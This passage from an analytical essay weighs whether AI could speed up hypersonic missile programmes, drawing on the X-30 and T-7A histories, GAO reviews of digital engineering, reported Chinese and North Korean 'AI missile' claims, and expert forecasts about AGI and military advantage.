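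The Australian start-up Hypersonix provides a rough comparison of development speed. Its DART AE, a three-metre test vehicle with a 3D-printed metal airframe and a hydrogen-burning scramjet, flew from Virginia on a Rocket Lab rocket on 27 February 2026. The project took less than 36 months from kickoff to launch, while Bistarkey says similarly complex missions typically take eight years or more. By that estimate, the project was at least about 2.7 times as fast as usual. If half of a project's time goes on thinking, making that thinking instant would only double its speed.

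Bistarkey credits commercial partnerships, 3D printing and a faster way of awarding contracts, and does not mention AI. The Defense Innovation Unit paid for the mission, so it has an interest in presenting it well. DART AE is a disposable demonstrator that carries no warhead, and a weapon would have to do much more. The US military thought the flight useful enough to give Hypersonix a second contract in December 2026, as Newdick reported.

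Investors are also paying for more tests. Hypersonica, a European start-up, raised €100 million after the first flight of its missile demonstrator and plans to use the money to speed up testing, according to Aviation Week's *Hypersonica To Accelerate Testing Pace With Funding Boost*. Some of these firms may miss their targets, and frequent flights are easier with a small demonstrator than with a complete missile. But forecasts of what AI will add should start from a testing rate that is already rising.

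Cheaper flights would also make AI more useful. In the hypothetical nine-year programme with six cycles, instant thinking only cut the total to four and a half years. If building and testing took three months per cycle instead of nine, human engineers would finish it in six years. Thinking would then take up three-quarters of the schedule, and instant thinking would cut the six years to 18 months.

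## Earlier design software and reported uses of AI in weapons programmes

Computers have become many millions of times faster since the 1980s, and engineers now use them for much of their calculation. Past programmes therefore give a rough idea of what happens when one part of development speeds up enormously, and they help in judging recent reports that AI is designing hypersonic weapons.

### The X-30 spaceplane

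The X-30 was meant to take off from a runway, accelerate towards Mach 25 on scramjets and reach orbit without dropping any stages. The US government began the programme in 1986. According to *The National Aero-Space Plane* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1989), a study for Congress, officials hoped to reach orbit by October 1996.

Wind tunnels could reproduce flight conditions only up to about Mach 8. Shock tunnels could match the pressure and energy of the air at up to Mach 20, but usually for a hundredth of a second or less. The designers relied heavily on CFD for higher speeds. Their calculations used a substantial share of US supercomputer capacity, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered simulation to be as important to the project as engines and materials.

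The programme office decided not to fly small uncrewed test vehicles first because it thought they would take too much time and money. It planned to check the calculations by flying the X-30 itself.

That left little room for error, because a scramjet's thrust at very high speed is only slightly greater than the vehicle's drag. In an invented example, engineers predict a thrust of 100 units and a drag of 90, which leaves 10 units to accelerate the vehicle. If the real thrust is 5% lower and the real drag 5% higher, only half a unit is left, and the vehicle accelerates 95% less than predicted.

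The Defense Science Board (1992), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the results. It praised the progress in calculation and materials but found fundamental uncertainties in boundary-layer transition, engine performance, control and weight. Even under optimistic assumptions, the design would not reach orbital speed. The board thought the X-30 was unlikely to fly before 2002 or reach orbit before 2005, about nine years later than officials had hoped in 1989.

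The calculations needed measurements that nobody had. Contractors said their simpler programs for predicting transition matched flight data from ballistic warheads to within 15%. But almost all of those warheads were cones whose skins burned away in flight, so they were a poor guide to the X-30. Quiet wind tunnels had provided data only up to about Mach 3.5. Designers who were too cautious about transition would make the vehicle too heavy to reach orbit, while too much optimism might leave it unable to survive the heat.

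The programme office proposed to continue with calculations and ground tests up to about Mach 8. Although the programme had exceptional computing power, the Defense Science Board thought this plan would "never resolve the fundamental technical issues". The board recommended uncrewed flights at about Mach 12 to 18, much like the tests the programme had earlier decided to skip.

However, some of the X-30's problems were reasoning bottlenecks. The board found that control had received little attention and that much of the analysis ignored airframe bending. The weight estimates also left too little margin for joints and fasteners. An AI could have found these weaknesses without new measurements, and might have shown years earlier that the design would fall short.

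The government cancelled the X-30 in 1993, before anyone had built one, and ended the project the following year. Money was a major reason. GAO's *National Aero-Space Plane* (1992) found that the technology phase was nearly five years late and a quarter of its tests were incomplete. Contractors estimated that two vehicles would cost about $17 billion, compared with an original projection of $3.1 billion. The Soviet threat had also faded, defence budgets were shrinking, and the armed services had not identified realistic missions for such a vehicle.

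### What faster computers changed

In June 1993, the world's fastest computer performed about 60 billion calculations a second on the test used for the Top500 ranking. By November 2024, the fastest performed about 1.7 billion billion, nearly 30 million times as many. Missile development has not sped up nearly as much. Dark Eagle took about seven years to develop, even with a glider shape from the 1970s.

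According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the National Aerospace Initiative* (2004), CFD and other design methods had matured significantly, but sustained flight at high Mach numbers with air-breathing engines "remained elusive". Heppenheimer writes in *Facing the Heat Barrier*, a NASA history of hypersonics, that many of the field's most important results came from experiments.

This history is strong evidence that faster calculation alone does not make a programme proportionally faster. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, because a supercomputer only solves the problem it is given, while an AI could also question the assumptions, choose the next experiment and redesign the vehicle. Some of these programmes might also have taken much longer without modern computers, but nobody can rerun them to find out. Engineers used part of the extra computing power to attempt harder designs,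 which would hide some of the time saved.

### Digital engineering on the T-7A trainer

Digital engineering replaces documents and early prototypes with shared computer models. It was supposed to speed up manufacture as well as design, because engineers can check that parts fit together before anyone makes them, and the factory can work from the same models.

The best-known American example is the T-7A Red Hawk, a training jet that Boeing developed with the Swedish company Saab. Boeing said the aircraft took 36 months to go from concept to first flight, in December 2016. The company also said it had cut assembly hours by 80% and halved software development time. The US Air Force chose the aircraft in September 2018 and originally planned to have it in service in 2024.

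The later stages went more slowly. Tests raised concerns that the ejection seat could injure pilots, and the aircraft tended to rock from side to side when its nose was at a steep angle to the airflow. In January 2025 the Air Force was aiming for the jet to enter service in 2027, more than ten years after its first flight. On that schedule, the quick first stage would account for less than a quarter of the total time.

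In May 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that digital engineering had been over-hyped. He estimated that it saved about 20% in time and cost, which would make a programme about 1.25 times as fast. His estimate was a rough judgement, since nobody had developed an equivalent jet by older methods for comparison.

The T-7A also flies at speeds for which engineers have decades of measurements. They have fewer measurements for modelling a hypersonic missile, so digital engineering might save less time. But an AI that could maintain the models, write the control software and plan the tests might save more time than the tools available to Boeing.

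### Digital models in hypersonic programmes

GAO reviewed six American hypersonic programmes in July 2024 and found that they had made limited use of these methods. It looked in particular for digital twins, virtual copies of a system that engineers update as the real one changes. An accurate twin can reduce the number of prototypes engineers have to build.

Only two programmes were using these tools or planned to use them. Officials in the Conventional Prompt Strike programme had found a 3D model useful but were struggling to combine the separate models of the missile's parts. The HALO programme, for a planned Navy anti-ship missile, required its contractors to supply detailed digital models that officials could assemble and test as a digital prototype.

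The other four used digital tools only to a limited degree, if at all. Soldiers tried out a virtual-reality model of the Army's launcher and found that some parts, such as a generator, were awkwardly placed for maintenance. HACM officials attempted fully digital design reviews but struggled with too many different software programs, licensing restrictions and limited computing power. They also had trouble giving access to the many Air Force staff involved.

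AI could help with some of these obstacles by writing software to connect incompatible models, or by checking that two contractors had used the same dimensions for a joint. It could not grant itself a software licence or permission to see a supplier's confidential design. A programme that started with the AI and its computing power in place would avoid some of these problems.

GAO also looked at iterative design, in which a company gets a basic version into use quickly and improves it in later rounds. All six programmes planned to deliver a basic version first. The Army, for example, postponed a requirement to carry Dark Eagle by rail because meeting it would have meant redesigning the launcher. HACM planned to fly a series of increasingly capable versions, and allowed for more flights than earlier programmes because it assumed some would fail. But only two programmes were asking the people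 who would operate and maintain the weapons for advice on the design.

GAO recommended that four programmes assess whether more digital engineering would be worthwhile. Three had responded by February 2026, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. The Army decided that a complete digital twin was not practical or cost-effective because it planned to build few missiles. HACM's managers considered a digital twin unnecessary for a weapon that is used once. The Navy's SM-6 Block IB, an upgraded ship-launched missile, would use digital engineering mainly for its new rocket motor.

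The Navy concluded in November 2024 that the HALO programme would probably cost more than its budget allowed, and effectively cancelled it before the design was complete, so HALO never became a test of the approach.

GAO based its case for digital tools mainly on the experience of successful commercial companies, and did not measure how much time the tools would save on a missile. The Army's objection also depends on the cost of building a digital twin. If AI made twins cheap to build, one might be worthwhile even for a few dozen missiles, but engineers would still have to measure real missiles to make the twin accurate.

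### The Chinese AI that studied shock waves

In March 2022 several news outlets reported that Chinese researchers had built an AI to design hypersonic weapons. In the South China Morning Post article *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design*, Chen attributed the claim to the researchers. Asia Times wrote that the system could "independently design" such weapons, and that if this was true, China could move further ahead of the United States.

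The work described in these articles was much narrower. A team led by Le Jialing at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre had built a system that found shock waves in images from wind-tunnel tests. The team published its results on 16 March in the Journal of Propulsion Technology, which China's aerospace defence industry runs. Le had advised the Chinese military on hypersonic weapons for more than 30 years, so the research was clearly connected to real programmes.

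The system used unsupervised segmentation, which divides an image into regions by features such as brightness and colour, without learning from labelled examples. This is useful because a wind-tunnel test can produce thousands of images a second, which researchers would otherwise have to examine by eye. To design a weapon, a program that finds shock waves in these images would also have to choose changes to the vehicle's shape and predict how each would affect the flow, heating, weight and control.

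Taiwan News reported that the AI recognised shock waves with "85% more accuracy than a human" in one test. This more likely means that the AI agreed with human experts about 85% of the time, because researchers usually treat human labels as the correct answers in tests like this. That would also fit Chen's statement that the AI identified most of the shock waves. Taken literally, the reported figure would be possible only if people were right no more than 54% of the time, because 1.85 times any higher score would exceed 100%.

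The system took nine seconds to process an image on an ordinary graphics card. At that speed, one card would need two and a half hours for 1,000 images, although several cards could share the work. The system could save researchers much tedious effort, but it would shorten a programme only if the next design or test was waiting for the results.

### AI aboard a missile

Some reports of "AI missiles" describe AI used to guide the missile in flight, not to design it. On 3 October 2026 North Korea launched a missile that it said used AI to adjust its path in flight. According to New Vision's *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (2026), Kim Jong Un's sister said the missile could change course at low altitude and that there was "no way to avoid" an attack. South Korea's defence ministry replied that South Korean and US defences could have intercepted it.

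North Korean state media said the missile hit a target 1,000 kilometres away, while South Korea's military estimated that it flew more than 700 kilometres (The Korea Times, *N. Korea's Kim oversees hypersonic missile launch, calls for bolstering war deterrent*, 2026). Experts thought it might have been a Hwasong-16 Na, a medium-range hypersonic missile.

Even a confirmed change of course would not prove that the missile carried AI, because missiles with conventional control software can also turn. North Korea's claim, if true, would still not be evidence that AI helped to design the missile or shortened its development. TechRadar's *China claims its AI missile system can track F-22 and F-35* (August 2026) describes Chinese laboratory tests of software that recognises aircraft by the heat of their engines, which is also not evidence that AI helped to design a missile.

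A project at Sandia National Laboratories, which builds and tests experimental gliders for the US government, could affect development more. Sandia said that planning a test launch takes weeks and that AI could cut planning to minutes for weapons in service. It also aimed to cut 12 hours of calculation to a thousandth of a second on a small computer aboard the vehicle, which would be about 43 million times faster.

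The main purpose of Sandia's project was to make finished weapons quicker to use. The same methods might save a few weeks before each test flight, but only if the missile and the test range were ready. These were Sandia's aims when it announced the project, rather than results.

### Design cycles cut from a month to days

According to Aerospace America, Specter Aerospace, which is developing hypersonic vehicles, said at a conference in January 2026 that design software sold by nTop had helped it cut a design cycle from 30 days to one or two. Specter also said it could design, analyse, optimise and validate a whole vehicle in less than a month, and that it hoped to fly one within a year.

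The saving comes mostly from how nTop's software represents shapes. In ordinary design software, changing one part can break another part's model, so engineers have to repair the model and rebuild the simulation grid. Specter says nTop's models do not break when a part is changed, so it can produce many versions of an engine part automatically. Aerospace America's account does not describe the software as AI.

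Bradley Rothenberg, nTop's chief executive, said that geometry was the bottleneck, rather than analysis or manufacturing. His company sells geometry software, but the many grid failures in the *WingBench* experiment are independent evidence of the problem. Even if a design is easy to redraw, it may still be hard to manufacture.

Rothenberg also mentioned Mach XL, a Navy project that aims to fly a hypersonic vehicle less than a year after starting from nothing. The Navy wants a digital model within 30 days. Cutting that to two days, with nothing else changed, would shorten a year-long project to 337 days, making it 1.08 times as fast. If the year included six such design cycles one after another, the same improvement would save 168 days and make the project almost 1.9 times as fast. The benefit depends heavily on how many design cycles the rest of the work has to wait for.

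The claim is plausible for that stage, but Specter had still to show how quickly its designs would reach a successful flight.

### Has AI shortened a whole programme?

No public case shows that AI has shortened a hypersonic weapons programme from start to finish. To show this, a government or company would have to publish the programme's dates and explain what the AI did. It would also need a fair comparison, because a programme might finish early if it had more money, more test flights or a less ambitious design. For instance, Hypersonix developed DART AE unusually quickly, but its American sponsor did not credit AI.

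It may be too early to see whether AI shortens weapons programmes. Dark Eagle began in 2019 and HACM in 2022, before AI agents could do much engineering. A programme that began with the strongest models of 2026 would barely have started building hardware, so even a large benefit would not yet show in its completion date.

Secrecy also makes the lack of public cases weak evidence that AI has not helped. Governments classify their weapons work, and contractors have commercial reasons to hide methods that give them an advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has already substantially shortened a programme somewhere, and a 30% chance that such a success would have become public. The lack of public cases should lower the first estimate only to about 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). If successes became public 90% of the time, it would lower the estimate to about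 9%.

Publicity is selective too. Software companies want customers, and governments may want rivals to believe that their weapons are more advanced than they are. A government whose programme had gained a large advantage might keep it secret.

Outsiders can still look for indirect signs. Satellites and radar can detect many launches, so an unusually short gap between a new missile's first flight and its deployment would be hard to hide completely. If a country began fielding several very different designs after only a few flights each, that would be stronger evidence of better engineering. Even then, outsiders would struggle to tell whether AI was responsible, because they could not see how many ground tests came first or how many engineers worked on the designs.

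## What security analysts and forecasters expect

There is no public case of AI shortening a whole missile programme, so governments have to plan partly on the judgement of experts. Expert judgement is most reliable when experts have made many similar predictions and learned how they turned out, which nobody has been able to do with superintelligence.

Experts who write about AI and war mostly study politics, strategy or AI, and few discuss missile engineering in detail. They usually ask whether AI would give one country a decisive military advantage. That is a different question from how quickly AI could design a weapon, because a country might develop missiles much faster and still gain little if its rivals did the same.

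### Superintelligence compared with a single weapon

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would work on every kind of weapon at once. He treated hypersonic missiles as an ordinary military technology by comparison, and thought the United States could fall behind in one or two such fields and make up for it elsewhere.

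His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but he estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. A country could gain a lead of that size in two or three years if it progressed at ten times the usual pace.

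The Gulf War is good evidence of how much a technological lead helps once soldiers have the weapons and know how to use them. But the coalition had spent years developing, building and practising with its guided bombs and stealth aircraft, so we can learn little from the war about how fast a country can reach that point.

If the tenfold speed-up applied evenly to missiles, Dark Eagle's seven years would shrink to about eight months. By the speed-up formula, instant thinking could achieve this only if thinking took up at least 90% of the schedule. Otherwise AI would also have to reduce the number of tests or speed up the physical work. Aschenbrenner expects robots to multiply the number of factories, but he concedes that unknown scientific limits and "many frictions" could slow progress. He gives no forecast for hypersonic missiles.

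### RAND on "wonder weapons"

RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, has published both a warning about sudden new weapons and a detailed argument against expecting them. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned a US Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might lead to the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon". AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of mental tasks.

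Mitre said only "might", gave no probability or date, and stated that the opinions were his own and not RAND's. His example was a cyberattack so effective that the enemy could not strike back in kind. That example does not apply easily to hypersonic weapons, because attack software can be copied as soon as it works, while a factory has to build every missile. Mitre also urged the government to experiment with AI and look for possible routes to a wonder weapon. He added that, historically, the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than inventing it first.

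The political scientist James Fearon argues the opposite in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks a decisive wonder weapon is too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race. Even if an AI had a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would still have to set up factories and production processes, and settle thousands of small questions on which different parts of an organisation disagree. The armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones. Fearon therefore expects a delay between idea and use in almost every case, though he does not estimate its length.

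He suspects that the country that used AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient would gain the most militarily. His view fits the production record of the missile shared by the US Army and Navy, whose factory makes six or seven a year.

Fearon and Aschenbrenner also disagree about missile defence, partly because of hypersonic missiles. Aschenbrenner imagines impenetrable defences, with robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Fearon replies that an attacker can use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably and add enough cheap decoys that no computer could work out where everything is. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country could keep its ability to retaliate without a revolutionary new missile.

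Other analysts have since reached conclusions closer to Fearon's. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists new military capabilities among five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China. It concludes that a country would still have to apply AGI to specific tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that expecting the first country to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming advantage could drive a dangerous race, a risk that would exist even if the expectation were wrong.

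### OpenAI's interviews

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in February 2026, is based partly on interviews with people who have held senior security posts. Pruet and colleagues thank 18 people for speaking to them, including a former deputy secretary of defense, the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, and managers from Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. One of the 18 was OpenAI's own chief economist. None of the 18 expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would change international security.

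In an example about submarines, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The next ten years would then produce a century of progress at the old rate, so sensing technology in 2040 would be at the level otherwise expected in about 2130. The US Navy plans to keep its new Columbia-class submarines in service until late this century. Before the last of them had made its first deployment, sensing technology would therefore be some 50 years beyond what the class was meant to face.

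The tenfold speedup in science is an assumption made to explore its consequences, so the example is not evidence that it will happen. The example also leaves out the work of building the sensors and placing them across an ocean. It is still a good argument that slow programmes are vulnerable to rapid scientific progress.

The first unresolved technical question that Pruet and colleagues list is when and how AI will accelerate militarily significant science. They think the case for a substantial acceleration is getting stronger, but they find very few measurements of AI's effect on science so far and no sound way to project it forward. They consider hypersonic missiles somewhat unpredictable too, but within a much narrower range than AI. For example, nobody seriously debates whether hypersonic missiles will let small groups undermine states.

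Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, has said that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process" and less on the technology. He compared an organisation that cannot absorb AI to a person with a wired jaw at a feast. In a missile programme, assimilation has to happen twice. Engineers have to bring AI into their work, and HACM's managers found this hard even with ordinary digital models. The armed forces then have to accept the finished missile, train with it and maintain it. AI could help with training and maintenance by simulating exercises or writing manuals, but Danzig's point is that an institution can refuse the help.

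The OpenAI paper shares an author with the Los Alamos paper that named hypersonic missiles among the uses of new materials, so their agreement counts for less than that of two independent papers. In that earlier paper, from November 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that defence planning depends on weapons programmes and science advancing at compatible speeds, and that AI will make those speeds incompatible. At the time, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they took little comfort from this because a rival would try to keep such a breakthrough secret.

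### Rivals adapt, and slow buyers fall behind

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger accepts that AGI would bring real military benefits but expects rivals to limit those benefits. He gives two main reasons.

Opponents respond to new weapons. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming equipment and simple netting. When a weapon gives one side a large advantage, countering it becomes the other side's most urgent task. Opponents also learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect planner would sometimes lose. Weisiger's example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940, a brilliant plan that could have ended with the German army surrounded if the French and British had understood it sooner. A better planner might have chosen the best gamble available, but could still have lost.

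His second reason is that an army using AGI would need constant resupply, because firepower between advanced militaries is so heavy that equipment does not survive for long. The rate at which factories could replace that equipment would limit what the AGI could achieve. This limit applies especially to hypersonic missiles, because each can be fired only once.

Weisiger's argument is about the advantage a country would gain in war, and it gives little reason to doubt that development could get faster. In one respect, it makes speed more valuable. If a rival changes its defences every year, a missile that takes seven years to develop will face defences its designers never saw. A team that could redesign and test a missile within a year would have a much better chance of keeping up.

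Davidson's post *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage* challenges the idea that a well-equipped military would have time to adapt, though it does not respond to Weisiger directly. If technology advances r times as fast as before and a military takes d years to buy it, the equipment it receives is out of date by r × d years of progress at the old rate. With progress 30 times as fast, a three-year delay leaves a military about 90 years behind, which Davidson rounds to 100.

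He also suggests that somebody with technology 30 to 100 years ahead might defeat the US military with a hundredth of its budget, or about $10 billion a year against roughly $1 trillion. A company or a faction within a government could then become a threat by avoiding the normal procurement process. His remedies include making procurement much faster, delaying technological progress until procurement catches up, and monitoring more closely for secret weapons projects.

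The formula is sound, but r has to describe technology that somebody can build. If AI made the science of missiles advance 30 times faster, but tests and factories let usable missiles improve only twice as fast, a three-year delay would mean losing six years of progress. Davidson also gives no calculation for the figure of a hundredth. At the Navy's latest estimate of $63 million to $71 million each, $10 billion would buy about 140 to 160 of the shared missiles, and the present factory would need at least 20 years to make them. A faction that wanted to move quickly would have to find a much cheaper weapon or secretly build its own factories.

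Slow procurement is still a stronger reason for concern than it was when technology changed slowly. If technology advanced three times as fast as before, a seven-year procurement like Dark Eagle's would leave a design as outdated as 21 years did at the old rate, unless engineers could update it along the way.

### The record of recent forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were the least accurate. AI experts came closer but still expected too little progress. Only the leaders of AI companies expected too much, and only slightly. Todd was more optimistic than most and predicted that AI models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems,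 but they had reached 94% by September.

That record is a reason to be wary of anyone who dismisses a forecast about AI because it sounds extreme. It is less clear whether it should also change expectations about missiles, because official plans for hypersonic vehicles have instead tended to be too optimistic.

| Forecast or plan | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |
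| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| X-30 reaches orbit by October 1996 | Never flew |
| Army completes its first Dark Eagle battery in 2023 | 2026 |
| HACM first flies in autumn 2025 | First known release reported in October 2026 |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because Todd scored forecasters, while the hardware dates came from officials who wanted their programmes to go ahead and so had reason to be optimistic. Independent forecasters might have expected the delays. A few examples also cannot represent all hardware, and Hypersonix's DART AE flew much sooner than such projects usually do.

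Forecasters seem to have underestimated how fast people would pay for AI. Because revenue depends on customers as well as on capable models, this is some evidence against assuming that institutions will always adopt AI slowly. But an air force needs evidence that a new missile is safe to carry under a bomber before accepting it, whereas a company can subscribe to a chatbot in an afternoon and cancel the next month.

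Past trends can also mislead forecasters in science. Generous and colleagues note that between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the hardest protein structures rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, predictions would have reached AlphaFold's accuracy in the 2070s, half a century later than they did. A new method could make forecasts about boundary-layer transition wrong in the same way, although AlphaFold had many measured structures to learn from and there are far fewer measurements from hypersonic flight.

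The speed-up formula roughly shows how much Todd's finding should matter. If thinking takes half the time in a programme, a forecaster who once expected AI to make thinking 10 times faster and now expects 100 times would barely change the forecast. Underestimating AI therefore leads to a large error in missile forecasts only if thinking takes up most of the schedule, or if smarter AI also reduces the number of tests.

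### Work that is easy or hard to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation that fits both halves of the table. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with answers somebody can check and its performance on open-ended tasks. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

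Pruet and colleagues make a similar observation but are more optimistic. They write that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, will solve any problem where people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. They also expect people to find ways to measure success on more and more kinds of problems.

Missiles fall somewhere between the two sides of the divide. Success is measurable, since a flight shows clearly enough whether a glider held together, but each test is slow and expensive. In code-breaking, by contrast, Generous and colleagues estimate that AI could generate and test a thousand new methods of factoring large numbers in a few minutes, for a few hundred dollars. At that price it makes sense to try ideas that will almost certainly fail. A thousand hypersonic flights would cost $6 billion even at $6 million each, the rough cost of a flight on the Pentagon's planned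 test programme. At the planned 50 flights a year, they would take 20 years.

The designers could check most of the thousand ideas on a computer and fly only the best few, but they would then depend on the simulation being right. Pruet and colleagues quote an earlier warning from Kapoor and Narayanan that AI might slow science by making better predictions from incorrect theories, because researchers would then keep those theories for longer. A surrogate model that accurately reproduces a flawed heating calculation could slow a missile programme in the same way. A failed flight would eventually expose the flaw, but perhaps only after the team had based its design on it.

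### What nobody has asked the engineers

None of these forecasts comes from a survey about hypersonic or aerospace development. OpenAI's interviews come closest, and several of the 18 interviewees work at laboratories that do hypersonic research. But the paper quotes selected remarks about AI and security in general. It does not report how many interviewees held each view, or give any estimate of how long an AI-assisted missile programme would take.

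A useful survey would ask hypersonic engineers and AI researchers about the same specific case, since each group knows things the other does not. Respondents might imagine an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as the best engineers but has only today's facilities, then estimate how many months would pass before the first successful flight and how many flights the team would need before production. The survey could then repeat the questions with ten times as many test slots. If the engineers' answers barely changed, they would be attributing the delay to something other than testing. The survey could also ask for predictions about programmes already under way with today's AI, which could be checked within a few years to see who had predicted well.
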